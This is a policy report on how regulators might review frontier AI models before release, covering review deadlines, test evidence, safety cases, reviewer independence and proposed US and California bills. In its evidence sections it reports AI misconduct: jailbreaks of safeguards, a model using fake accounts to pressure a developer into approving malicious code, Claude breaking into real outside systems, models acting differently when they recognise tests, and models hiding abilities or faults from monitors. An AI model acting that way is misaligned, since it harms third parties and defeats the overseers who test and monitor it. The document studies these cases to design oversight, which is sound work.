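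A 90-day review would also allow time for some experiments with people. To find out whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, for example, researchers have to recruit volunteers, give some the model and others only internet access, and compare the groups' results. This is hard to do in a month unless the preparations are complete before the model arrives. Even a 90-day review would not reveal faults that appear only after millions of people have used the model for a year.

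More staff can make up for some of the missing time. A team of 25 people who each work 40 hours a week works 2,000 hours in 14 days, about 4,300 in 30 days and about 12,900 in 90 days. A regulator could fit the 90-day total into 30 days by tripling the team. But a test of how an agent behaves over three weeks of continuous work takes three weeks regardless of the team's size.

Long hours of testing do not guarantee that testers will find every fault. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, was reportedly jailbroken after thousands of hours of testing.

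### One failed test under two rules

The difference between a 30-day and a 90-day review depends heavily on what happens when a model fails. Suppose a developer gives reviewers a model on 1 March 2027. The reviewers spend two-thirds of the permitted time on the first round of tests, and the model fails because users can easily get round its safeguards against hacking. The developer takes 14 days to fix it. If there is a retest, the model passes.

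| Event | 30-day rule | 90-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers receive the model | 1 March | 1 March |
| The model fails | 21 March | 30 April |
| The developer returns the repaired model | 4 April | 14 May |
| Review ends if the clock runs during repairs | 31 March, with no retest | 30 May, after a 16-day retest |
| Review ends if the clock stops during repairs | 14 April, after a 10-day retest | 13 June, after a 30-day retest |
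| Review ends if the clock starts again from zero | 4 May, after a full new review | 12 August, after a full new review |

If the clock keeps running, the 30-day period ends four days before the repaired model arrives, when the reviewers know only that the earlier version failed. Stopping the clock during repairs solves this and adds only 14 days to each schedule. If the clock restarts, the developer loses 34 days under the 30-day rule and 74 under the 90-day rule. This gives it a strong reason to test thoroughly before it applies, but also a reason to hide a fault it finds during the review.

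A 10-day retest may be enough if the developer has only added a filter around the model. If the developer has retrained the model, earlier results may no longer hold, and reviewers would need to repeat tests that the first version passed. The law could therefore pause the review period for ordinary repairs and start it over only when the weights have changed substantially.

The dates in the 90-day column also depend on reviewers using all the time they have. If they finished the first round in 20 days and the retest in 10, the model would pass on 14 April under either rule. If reviewers had to decide as soon as the tests were complete, a developer with a good model would lose nothing from the higher limit, but officials often use all the time a deadline allows. In the American scheme, partners would receive the model only after it passed. If their preview lasted 13 days, as it did for GPT-5.6,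 the public would get the model on 27 April after the quick review, or on 26 June after the 90-day review with a stopped clock.

Executive Order 14409 has no provision for a failed test or a retest. The framework built on it might have one, but the administration had not published the framework by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what was still unknown.

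An approval requirement would need such a provision, and also a rule for reviewers who miss their deadline. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the law could let the release go ahead and allow the regulator to restrict the model later. For an open-weight model, the law should require explicit approval, because finding a problem after release would be too late to help. The developer would need a way to force a decision, or officials could block the release by never deciding.

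## Setting the evidence a developer must provide

A reviewer also needs to know what to ask the developer for. Five kinds of evidence could help, and each answers a different question.

| Evidence | Question |
|---|---|
| Capability tests | Could the model cause serious harm, or help someone else to? |
| Safeguard tests | Can users get help with things the model should refuse? |
| Conduct tests | Does the model do harmful things that nobody asked for? |
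| Security audit | Could someone steal the model, or could it get out of its test environment? |
| Safety case | Does the evidence as a whole justify this release? |

A good result on one test doesn't make up for a bad result on another, because a model that refuses to help any criminal may still break into a server on its own.

### Testing what the model can do

In a capability test, testers give a model difficult tasks and count how many it completes. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of its own hardest software tasks, some of which involved research and development. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. It also occasionally misread detailed instructions, and on a separate research task it chose poor measures of success.

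METR had hoped to find an upper limit to Mythos 5's abilities, but these tasks were too easy. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic, and wrote that it would need more time, tests and information to be more confident.

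Success in such a test proves that the model has the ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because a better-equipped user might have got better results from the same model.

### Testing the safeguards

A safeguard test measures how easily someone can get the model to do what it should refuse. In autumn 2025 the Commerce Department's testing body, now called CAISI, sent openly malicious requests to several models using a common jailbreaking technique. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of them, while the American models used for comparison complied with 8 per cent.

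Such a test shows only whether a model resists one known technique. Britain's AISI also measures how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works on a wide range of harmful requests. In December 2025 it reported that finding one for biological misuse took about 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. Seven hours of expert work would deter most casual users, but probably not a group that had spent months planning an attack.

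Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. If each attempt to get past a safeguard succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is:

(1 − p)^n

If n independent test attacks all fail, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that the success rate is below 3/n. After 1,000 failed attempts, they can therefore be confident only that the rate is below 0.3 per cent. At a rate of 0.3 per cent, a million similar attempts by customers would produce 3,000 successes. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their later attempts are more likely to succeed.

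### Testing the model's own conduct

Conduct tests check whether a model causes harm that no user requested. The tests can also cause harm. When AISI tested Mythos 5, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this or better training explains why newer models behaved better.

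A developer can also search records of its models' past actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That scan missed some of the tests in which Claude had internet access, and a later check of those tests found a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

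The wider search is more reassuring than the first, but a Claude model reviewing transcripts might miss the same things that another Claude model missed when it acted. A reviewer could have people, or another company's model, check a random sample of the transcripts that Claude cleared.

The reviewer would also have to interpret the incidents. All four happened during hacking tests set up by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected it to the real internet. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint that Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later backed away from that claim. The setup clearly contributed, but a careful human tester who came across signs of a real company's systems would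 be expected to stop and ask.

### Auditing security

A security audit checks whether an outsider or a dishonest employee could copy the weights. Developers seldom publish full audits, since the details would help thieves. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said it used more than 100 controls. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 800 gigabytes. If the limit were one megabyte a second, copying the model would take more than nine days, which would give the company time to notice.

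This was Anthropic's own description. An auditor would test the limit by trying to get a large file out and would look for routes that bypass it.

The audit should also check that the protections described to the reviewer are running. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its misuse classifiers that it had missed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. A safeguard test on a correctly configured copy of the model would not have found that gap. The auditor could also have checked the internet connection in the hacking tests before Claude used it.

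### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written them for decades. An AI developer that writes one must explain why its test results justify the release, so a reviewer can look for the weakest step in the argument.

In October 2025, Anthropic published an early example of a developer's safety evidence for AI models, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report concluded that the company's models carried a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of actions that could contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low.

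Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, is 186 pages long. Its section on misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, rests on eight claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the faults it knows about would do little harm. It considers it very unlikely that a model has a severe, unnoticed fault that affects its behaviour in all situations. It expects its monitoring and other controls to prevent faults that appear only in some situations from causing a catastrophe.

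Anthropic is less confident about its controls if the model has an unnoticed fault that affects everything it does. It claims only that the resulting harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated", so its argument depends heavily on there being no such fault. Anthropic gives four reasons to believe there is none: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests.

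These reasons are not fully independent of the other claims. If a model could hide its abilities, it might also hide its faults from the alignment tests, and one mistake would then undermine two parts of the argument. The limitations Anthropic lists for its analysis include stronger hidden abilities and possible sudden changes in abilities or behaviour as models grow. Anthropic also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which a regulator could hardly treat as independent.

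### METR's review of the misalignment argument

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in its previous report. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that part of the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

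Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk as of July was low. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Results are weak evidence that a model is safe if a dangerous model would have produced much the same ones. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

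METR (2026) had made a similar criticism earlier, in a review of the February risk report. It accepted that the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research was very low, but did not think Anthropic's evidence adequately supported that conclusion.

A law on release review would have to set a rule for such cases. METR's findings would have been enough to approve Anthropic's models if reviewers only had to believe that a model was probably safe, but they would have been grounds for refusal if the developer had to demonstrate safety. Drug regulators use the stricter rule, but they can ask for a clinical trial. Nobody has a comparably reliable test for misalignment, so a strict rule might block every frontier model, including harmless ones.

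### Missing abilities and effective safeguards

A developer can argue that its model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, or because safeguards prevent anyone from using that ability. The same test result can mean different things for the two arguments. A model that gives no useful answers to questions about making a pathogen may be unable to answer them, in which case a jailbreak will not help an attacker. But if the model is able to answer and refuses, the public's safety depends on the refusal holding up against everyone who tries to get around it.

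To find out whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or its safeguards are blocking it, testers need a version without those safeguards. If that version also fails after serious efforts to draw out the ability, the developer has a good argument that the ability is missing. The safeguards on the customer version then matter little for that danger, and the argument still holds if the weights are stolen, at least until someone trains the stolen model further.

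Each generation of models makes it harder for developers to argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities. METR could not find an upper limit to Mythos 5's abilities with its hardest tasks. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones, according to the commentary on its August report. Once a model can do something dangerous, the developer can only argue that safeguards will contain it.

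That argument is harder to make because the developer has to show that its safeguards will stop people who have not yet tried to get round them, that they are active on every route to the model, and that nobody can steal the weights. If the danger comes from the model itself, the developer's monitoring must also catch a model that may be good at avoiding detection. METR relied on these protections least when it agreed that the risk was low. If the next model is much more capable and the protections are no better, METR's reason for agreeing no longer holds.

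A reviewer should therefore ask for more evidence about safeguards and security as models become more capable, even if the previous model passed easily. Developers of open-weight models can use only the first argument, so these models will become harder to approve as they improve, unless society becomes better at withstanding the harm.

### How often reviewers would be wrong

Reviewers will sometimes pass a dangerous model and sometimes block a safe one. Suppose that 1 model in 50 is dangerous, and that reviewers block 80 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, they would block 16 of the 20 dangerous ones and pass the other 4. They would also block 98 of the 980 safe ones.

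Share of blocked models that are dangerous = 16 / (16 + 98) = 14 per cent

Share of passed models that are dangerous = 4 / (4 + 882) = 0.45 per cent

About six in seven blocked models are therefore safe. The review is still useful because it lowers the chance that a released model is dangerous from 2 per cent to about 0.45 per cent.

Now suppose that 1 model in 10 is dangerous and nothing else changes. About 47 per cent of the blocked models and 2.4 per cent of the models that pass are then dangerous. A model that passes this review is more likely to be dangerous than an unreviewed model was in the first example. As dangerous abilities become more common, passing the same tests gives less assurance that a model is safe.

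Whether it is worth blocking six safe models to stop one dangerous one depends on how harmful each mistake is. Let C be the benefit lost by holding back a safe model and L the harm from releasing a dangerous one. In the first example, blocking the flagged models prevents harm of 16L and loses benefits of 98C, so it is worthwhile if L is more than about six times C. Releasing the models that pass brings benefits of 882C and harm of 4L, so it is worthwhile only if L is less than about 220 times C.

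The regulator should follow the test results when L is between those limits. Below the lower limit, the review does more harm than good. Above the upper limit, the review is too weak to justify releasing even the models that pass it. An engineered pandemic could easily do more than 220 times as much harm as a delayed product, so reviewers would need a much better test for biological weapons than the one in this example.

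A regulator could also set a stricter bar with the same tests. If reviewers then caught 95 per cent of dangerous models but flagged 30 per cent of safe ones, out of 1,000 models they would catch three more dangerous ones and block 196 more safe ones, or about 65 safe models for each extra dangerous one. That is a lot of safe models to lose if a block is permanent. If the developer can repair the model and return in two weeks, C is much smaller and the stricter bar is easier to justify.

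No regulator knows these error rates, and measuring them through ordinary reviews would take years. In the first example, an office that reviewed 20 models a year would receive a dangerous one about every two and a half years and miss one about every twelve years. It could learn faster by giving reviewers models with deliberate faults and checking who finds them. Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025. It trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to work out what was wrong. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. The test was far too small to establish a detection rate, but it suggests that reviewers who can only send questions to a model will miss more faults than those with fuller access.

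### Fixed pass marks or judgement

With a fixed pass mark, such as China's requirement that at least 90 per cent of answers be acceptable, developers know what they must achieve. Officials have less room to favour one company, and a court can check whether they applied the rule. But developers can train their models for the test, and once every leading model passes, the test no longer helps reviewers tell them apart.

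People can also disagree about whether a model has reached a threshold. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had seen a great deal of private evidence by then, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the redacted evidence could support several interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to put it together. A rule that blocked every model above the threshold might have led to a long argument about whether it applied, and then stopped models that METR considered low-risk.

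Anthropic had also updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons since its previous report. It may have had good reasons, since early thresholds are often badly worded. But if a legal requirement depended on such a threshold, any change would need the regulator's approval. Otherwise, a developer could raise the threshold as its model approached it.

Case-by-case judgement lets reviewers consider unusual results that no rule covers, but it also makes decisions harder to predict and easier to influence. These problems matter less if reviewers must give written reasons that the developer can challenge.

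The two methods suit different kinds of evidence. Some security requirements are simple enough for a fixed rule. For example, a model should fail if its misuse classifiers are switched off or if any employee acting alone can copy the weights. A fixed score on hacking tasks can trigger closer examination. Assessing misalignment needs judgement, because no agreed score shows that a model is safe.

A rule may also look more exact than it is. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) describes a draft under which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The draft specifies how large the harm must be, but officials would still have to decide how likely. A 0.45 per cent chance of a pandemic is a serious risk, yet a court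 might not call it imminent. Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, thought the draft set "an enormously high bar".

### Reporting the results

Anthropic's June 2026 framework would have federal law cover reporting duties closely related to testing models for catastrophic risks. Meeting the federal requirements would not by itself protect a developer from liability under state law. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft bill represents the framework's proposals. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would give evaluators 72 hours after completing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department about any imminent risk they found from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

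The 72 hours start when the assessment ends. An evaluator who found a way to make a weapon on the third day of a two-month assessment could apparently wait until the end to report it. It would be safer to start the 72 hours when the evaluator finds the danger, and to let the evaluator correct the report later.

Reviewers also need test results that do not indicate an emergency, including those from tests the developer abandoned or repeated. Suppose a dangerous model has an even chance of passing a test. If the developer can run the test three times and submit only the best result, the model's chance of passing rises to 87.5 per cent. If developers must register each test before running it, reviewers can tell when a result has been left out.

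The public doesn't need to see everything the reviewer sees, but redactions can prevent anyone else from checking an assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from what it notes. For the November assessment, Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A regulator could require such a table in every public summary, while keeping the full record for its own staff and for any court that hears an appeal.

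## Deciding who reviews models and who can block a release

After a developer submits its evidence, someone has to decide whether it is good enough. This involves setting the standard, testing the model and deciding whether to block the release. One body could do all three jobs quickly and cheaply, but it could also adjust how it applies its own standard to get the result it wants, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

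Dividing the work also has drawbacks. Each handover takes time, and after a disaster the testers can blame the standard while the official who approved the model blames the testers. The division matters most when officials can shut down a company's main product, because the company and the public both need a way to check that decision.

### Four kinds of reviewer

A civilian agency such as CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, can publish its methods and defend its findings in open court. Its main weakness is recruitment, because AI companies offer experienced researchers several times a civil servant's salary. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, proposed by U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would give the testing to the Department of Energy. That department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it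 already has secure facilities and scientists with security clearances.

A security agency such as the NSA knows what skilled attackers can already do and can test a model against secret intelligence. It would struggle to justify blocking a release in public without revealing some of that intelligence. It also uses software flaws to spy on foreign governments, so it might have its own reasons to want a model that finds them.

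Governments can also leave the testing to private auditors. According to Johnson's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, although lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. In August California's legislature approved SB 813, a framework for outside safety assessments (MLex, *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks*, 2026). The state then adopted what the governor's office called the nation's first standards for independent AI audits (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, 2026).

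The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require some AI developers to hire an auditor licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The requirement would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The auditor could see unredacted records and would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not get a final report softened before officials saw it.

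The developer would still choose the auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top grades to mortgage securities that soon collapsed, while being paid by the banks that issued them. The bill tries to counter a similar conflict of interest by making auditors disclose their funding and prove that they are independent of the industry. Auditors would also have a good reason to report their doubts, because an auditor would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

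Victims of a catastrophe could sue the auditor only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Few organisations would take the work without this protection, because the damages from one catastrophe could bankrupt any of them. But the protection also means that a careless auditor risks little more than its licence and reputation.

Evaluators placed inside companies would see more than visiting auditors, including how staff use a model from day to day and which tests the company quietly drops. AB 1, a California bill from December 2026, would have the state assign these evaluators to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research, according to *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office. A developer therefore could not pick a lenient evaluator. But evaluators who work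 beside a company's staff for years may come to share the staff's views, so the state would need to rotate them.

| Reviewer | Expertise | Access | Independence | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian agency | Broad, if it can recruit | Whatever the law or an agreement allows | Does not need developers' money, but exposed to political pressure | Public salaries |
| Security agency | Strong on hacking, weaker on biology | The model and secret intelligence | May want the model for its own work | Public salaries |
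| Licensed auditor | Can recruit from industry | Unredacted records, under the FRONTIER Act | Needs developers' business | Fees from the developer |
| Embedded evaluator | Deep knowledge of one company | Daily contact with staff and systems | Good if the state assigns them, weaker the longer they stay | Could come from the state or a levy on developers |

### Political pressure on federal reviewers

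In November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), relied on unnamed sources and said the arrangement raised concerns about the centre's independence.

Some contact between the White House and the testers is reasonable, since the White House coordinates federal agencies and needs to know if a new model can attack banks. But informal reporting may leave no record. If a White House office asked testers to soften a finding about a favoured company's model, readers of the final report could not tell. Congress could require the testers to log such contacts and send their findings to the White House and congressional committees at the same time.

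The NSA has a different problem, because its director both sets and applies the secret standard under Executive Order 14409. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the non-profit MITRE check that standard. Their government contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They may therefore find it easier to stand up to a developer than to the NSA.

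Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would decide whether to block a model. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security and would have to consult that official, but could ignore the advice. The Secretary is also responsible for promoting American business. The bill's main safeguard is a written record. A final order would have to state the facts and reasons behind it, and the Secretary would have to send it to Congress within three days. If the department had published test methods for the danger in question, the Secretary would also have to include a technical assessment that used them. Congress could then see when a decision went against the testers' findings.

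### Staff and money

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme but no new funding, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out. The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of a public register of developers. The Act contains no appropriation for the new Under Secretary's office, which would have 180 days to write its main rules.

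The cost need not be high. Suppose 30 models a year need a review, and each review takes 4,300 hours, about what 25 people can do in 30 days. If a tester works 1,800 hours a year and costs $400,000 including equipment and overheads:

30 × 4,300 / 1,800 = about 72 testers

72 × $400,000 = about $29 million a year

That is less than 1 per cent of the yearly AI spending of a developer that barely qualifies for the FRONTIER Act's top tier. The $400,000 is generous by civil service standards, but the estimate leaves out the computing power for the tests. Finding 72 suitable people would still be harder than paying them, especially if the office had to exclude anyone with recent ties to the companies it reviews.

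### The proposed powers to block a model

None of the proposals below had become law by early December 2026. The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which is mainly about construction, also has a clause on approving models. A dash means that the sponsors' summaries and press reports don't cover that point.

| Proposal | Trigger | Burden of proof | Deadline | Penalty | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
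| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without taking part in federal testing | Developer must cooperate but has no safety standard to meet | None for finishing the tests | At least $1 million a day | None in the bill |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Imminent catastrophic risk from a model above 10^26 operations | Secretary must show "adequate evidence" at a hearing | Provisional order lasts up to 45 days, final order 90 days, renewable | Up to $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison if wilful | Hearing in the department, then federal court |
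| Senate talks | Advanced model judged unsafe | — | — | — | Federal court |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | — | Evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours of finishing | — | — |
| California AB 1 | State emergency order, for instance to contain a safety incident | — | Developers report incidents within 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk | Yes, under section 11 | — |
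| California SB 27 | State decision to delay or limit internal use of models that automate AI research | — | Monthly reports on the use of computing power | Yes, under section 6 | — |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would block a developer that refused to take part in the tests, but a developer could still release a model that failed all of them. The department could delay a release by demanding the model's code, training data and weights, because the developer could not release the model until it complied. Chemical Facility Security News calls this a de facto regulatory scheme and expects it to become active regulation. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action since the bill went to committee on the day it was introduced, though a longer bill from Sen. Blackburn's office contains sections with the same headings.

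The FRONTIER Act lets the government block a model's training and internal use as well as its release. An order could therefore have applied to the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, if the danger had been great enough. It would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

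The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might have prevented the improvised restrictions of June 2026. But an official who cited another reason, such as ordinary espionage, could perhaps still use export controls.

As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the bill after the House sent it to two committees on 23 July. Both federal bills will lapse if they do not pass before the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

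In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have discussed a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Under the bill, the government could block certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. In September the senators had not published the text and were still arguing about who should run the tests, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Cruz had cancelled a committee session planned for the summer but said one might still take place.

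California's two bills, AB 1 and SB 27, date from 7 December, the first day of the state's new legislative session. AB 1 would let the Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's training, use or release, Newsweek reports. It would also lower the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP and treat AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz supports AB 1 but expects its authors to fix some technical problems. He also supports SB 27, which he considers much more aggressive, but writes that he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier for fear that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively.

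### What counts as an imminent catastrophe

Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act use the same numbers, 50 people and $1 billion. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that under Anthropic's draft, the threat must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI that has gone beyond human control. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, but it counts only serious injuries and requires all the harm to come from a single incident.

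A model that gave novices a workable method for making a dangerous virus would probably meet this trigger, as would agents that could shut down a region's hospitals. The damage from the Hugging Face attack would not have met it, because nobody was hurt and the economic loss was small. To use the trigger, officials would have had to argue that the same agents might soon do something far worse. The FRONTIER Act would also not cover harm that builds up from many small incidents. If criminals used a model for 20,000 separate frauds of $100,000 each, the victims would lose $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold.

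The word "imminent" is harder to apply than the numbers. Compare two models:

Model A: 90 per cent chance of killing 60 people = 54 expected deaths

Model B: 0.1 per cent chance of killing 1 million people = 1,000 expected deaths

Officials could easily describe the danger from model A as imminent. They might fail to make the same case for model B, even though it would cause nearly 20 times as many deaths on average.

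The FRONTIER Act's definition may help them. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of harm on this scale. Read literally, this covers a present risk of deaths that are still years away, such as the risk from a model that would let terrorists start a two-year weapons project tomorrow. A developer fighting an order would argue for the everyday meaning of "imminent", in which the disaster itself must be close. Congress could prevent that dispute by stating in the law that the harm need not be close and indicating roughly how probable it must be.

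Anthropic's draft would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Nathan Calvin's complaint that the draft sets "an enormously high bar" is fair if blocking a release is the government's only remedy. But when one department holds so much power, a high bar makes it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike. Courts are also more likely to accept a narrow restriction than a broad one.

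A law could avoid some of this trade-off by setting different standards for different measures. Strong evidence of a serious but uncertain danger might justify a two-week delay or limiting access to trusted partners, while a complete block would have to meet the higher standard. The FRONTIER Act already lets the Secretary restrict particular users or uses instead of the whole model, but it requires the same finding of imminent catastrophic risk for each type of restriction.

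### Appealing against an order

The FRONTIER Act allows the Secretary to act quickly and makes the developer wait for a judge. If the Secretary believes that the danger leaves no time for a warning, a provisional order can take effect without one. The longest schedule then looks like this:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order and must obey it |
| 10 | Last day to request a hearing |
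| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to rule on that request |
| 45 | The order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final one |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

The department holds the hearing itself, before the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chooses. The Secretary must share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it, but the bill does not define "adequate". A developer that requested a hearing on the first day could have a ruling by day 31, and the provisional order would then lapse by day 38 unless a final order replaced it.

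No court could review the order until it became final, except for some constitutional claims. The export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under this bill a similar shutdown could begin and end without a judge considering whether the evidence justified it. That may be acceptable in a real emergency, but it also lets officials delay a launch for several weeks on weak evidence. The bill limits repeated delays by forbidding a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different.

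A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court could overturn the order if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. Judges applying this standard usually ask whether an official considered the evidence and gave a rational explanation. They do not decide for themselves whether the model is dangerous, so the Secretary's technical assessment would matter a great deal.

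### Whether publishing weights is speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, orders that block speech before it is published. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying such an order. Requiring approval for open-weight models would raise a similar problem, because developers would need permission to put a file on the internet.

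The courts have not settled whether a file of model weights counts as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that an encryption program's source code was speech and that the export licensing rules for it were an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning is harder to apply to weights because, although researchers study and share them, nobody can read billions of numbers as a programmer reads code.

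The government would probably rely on *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. A regulator could make the same argument about model weights that help people build weapons. It would have an easier case against a model on the developer's own servers, because an order would stop the company from running a service but leave it free to publish what it liked about the model. Customers might still claim a right to receive the model's answers.

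If a court treated weights as speech, a narrow trigger would help the government. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Potter Stewart voted against the restraint because he was not convinced that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". A finding that a model would help terrorists kill thousands of people comes much closer to that description than a finding that the model is generally unsafe. In 1979 a federal judge blocked a magazine article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after others published similar information.

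The FRONTIER Act's procedure would be more vulnerable to constitutional challenge than its trigger. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court promptly and prove its case there. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer has to sue, and usually has to wait for a final order first. The bill lets courts hear claims that the blocking power itself is unconstitutional, but it is less clear whether a developer could immediately challenge a particular order as a violation of its right to publish while accepting that the power is generally valid. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the Secretary to ask a judge to confirm any order against an open-weight model within a few days. This would cause the government little delay, because the order could stay in force while the judge considered it.

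### State laws and federal preemption

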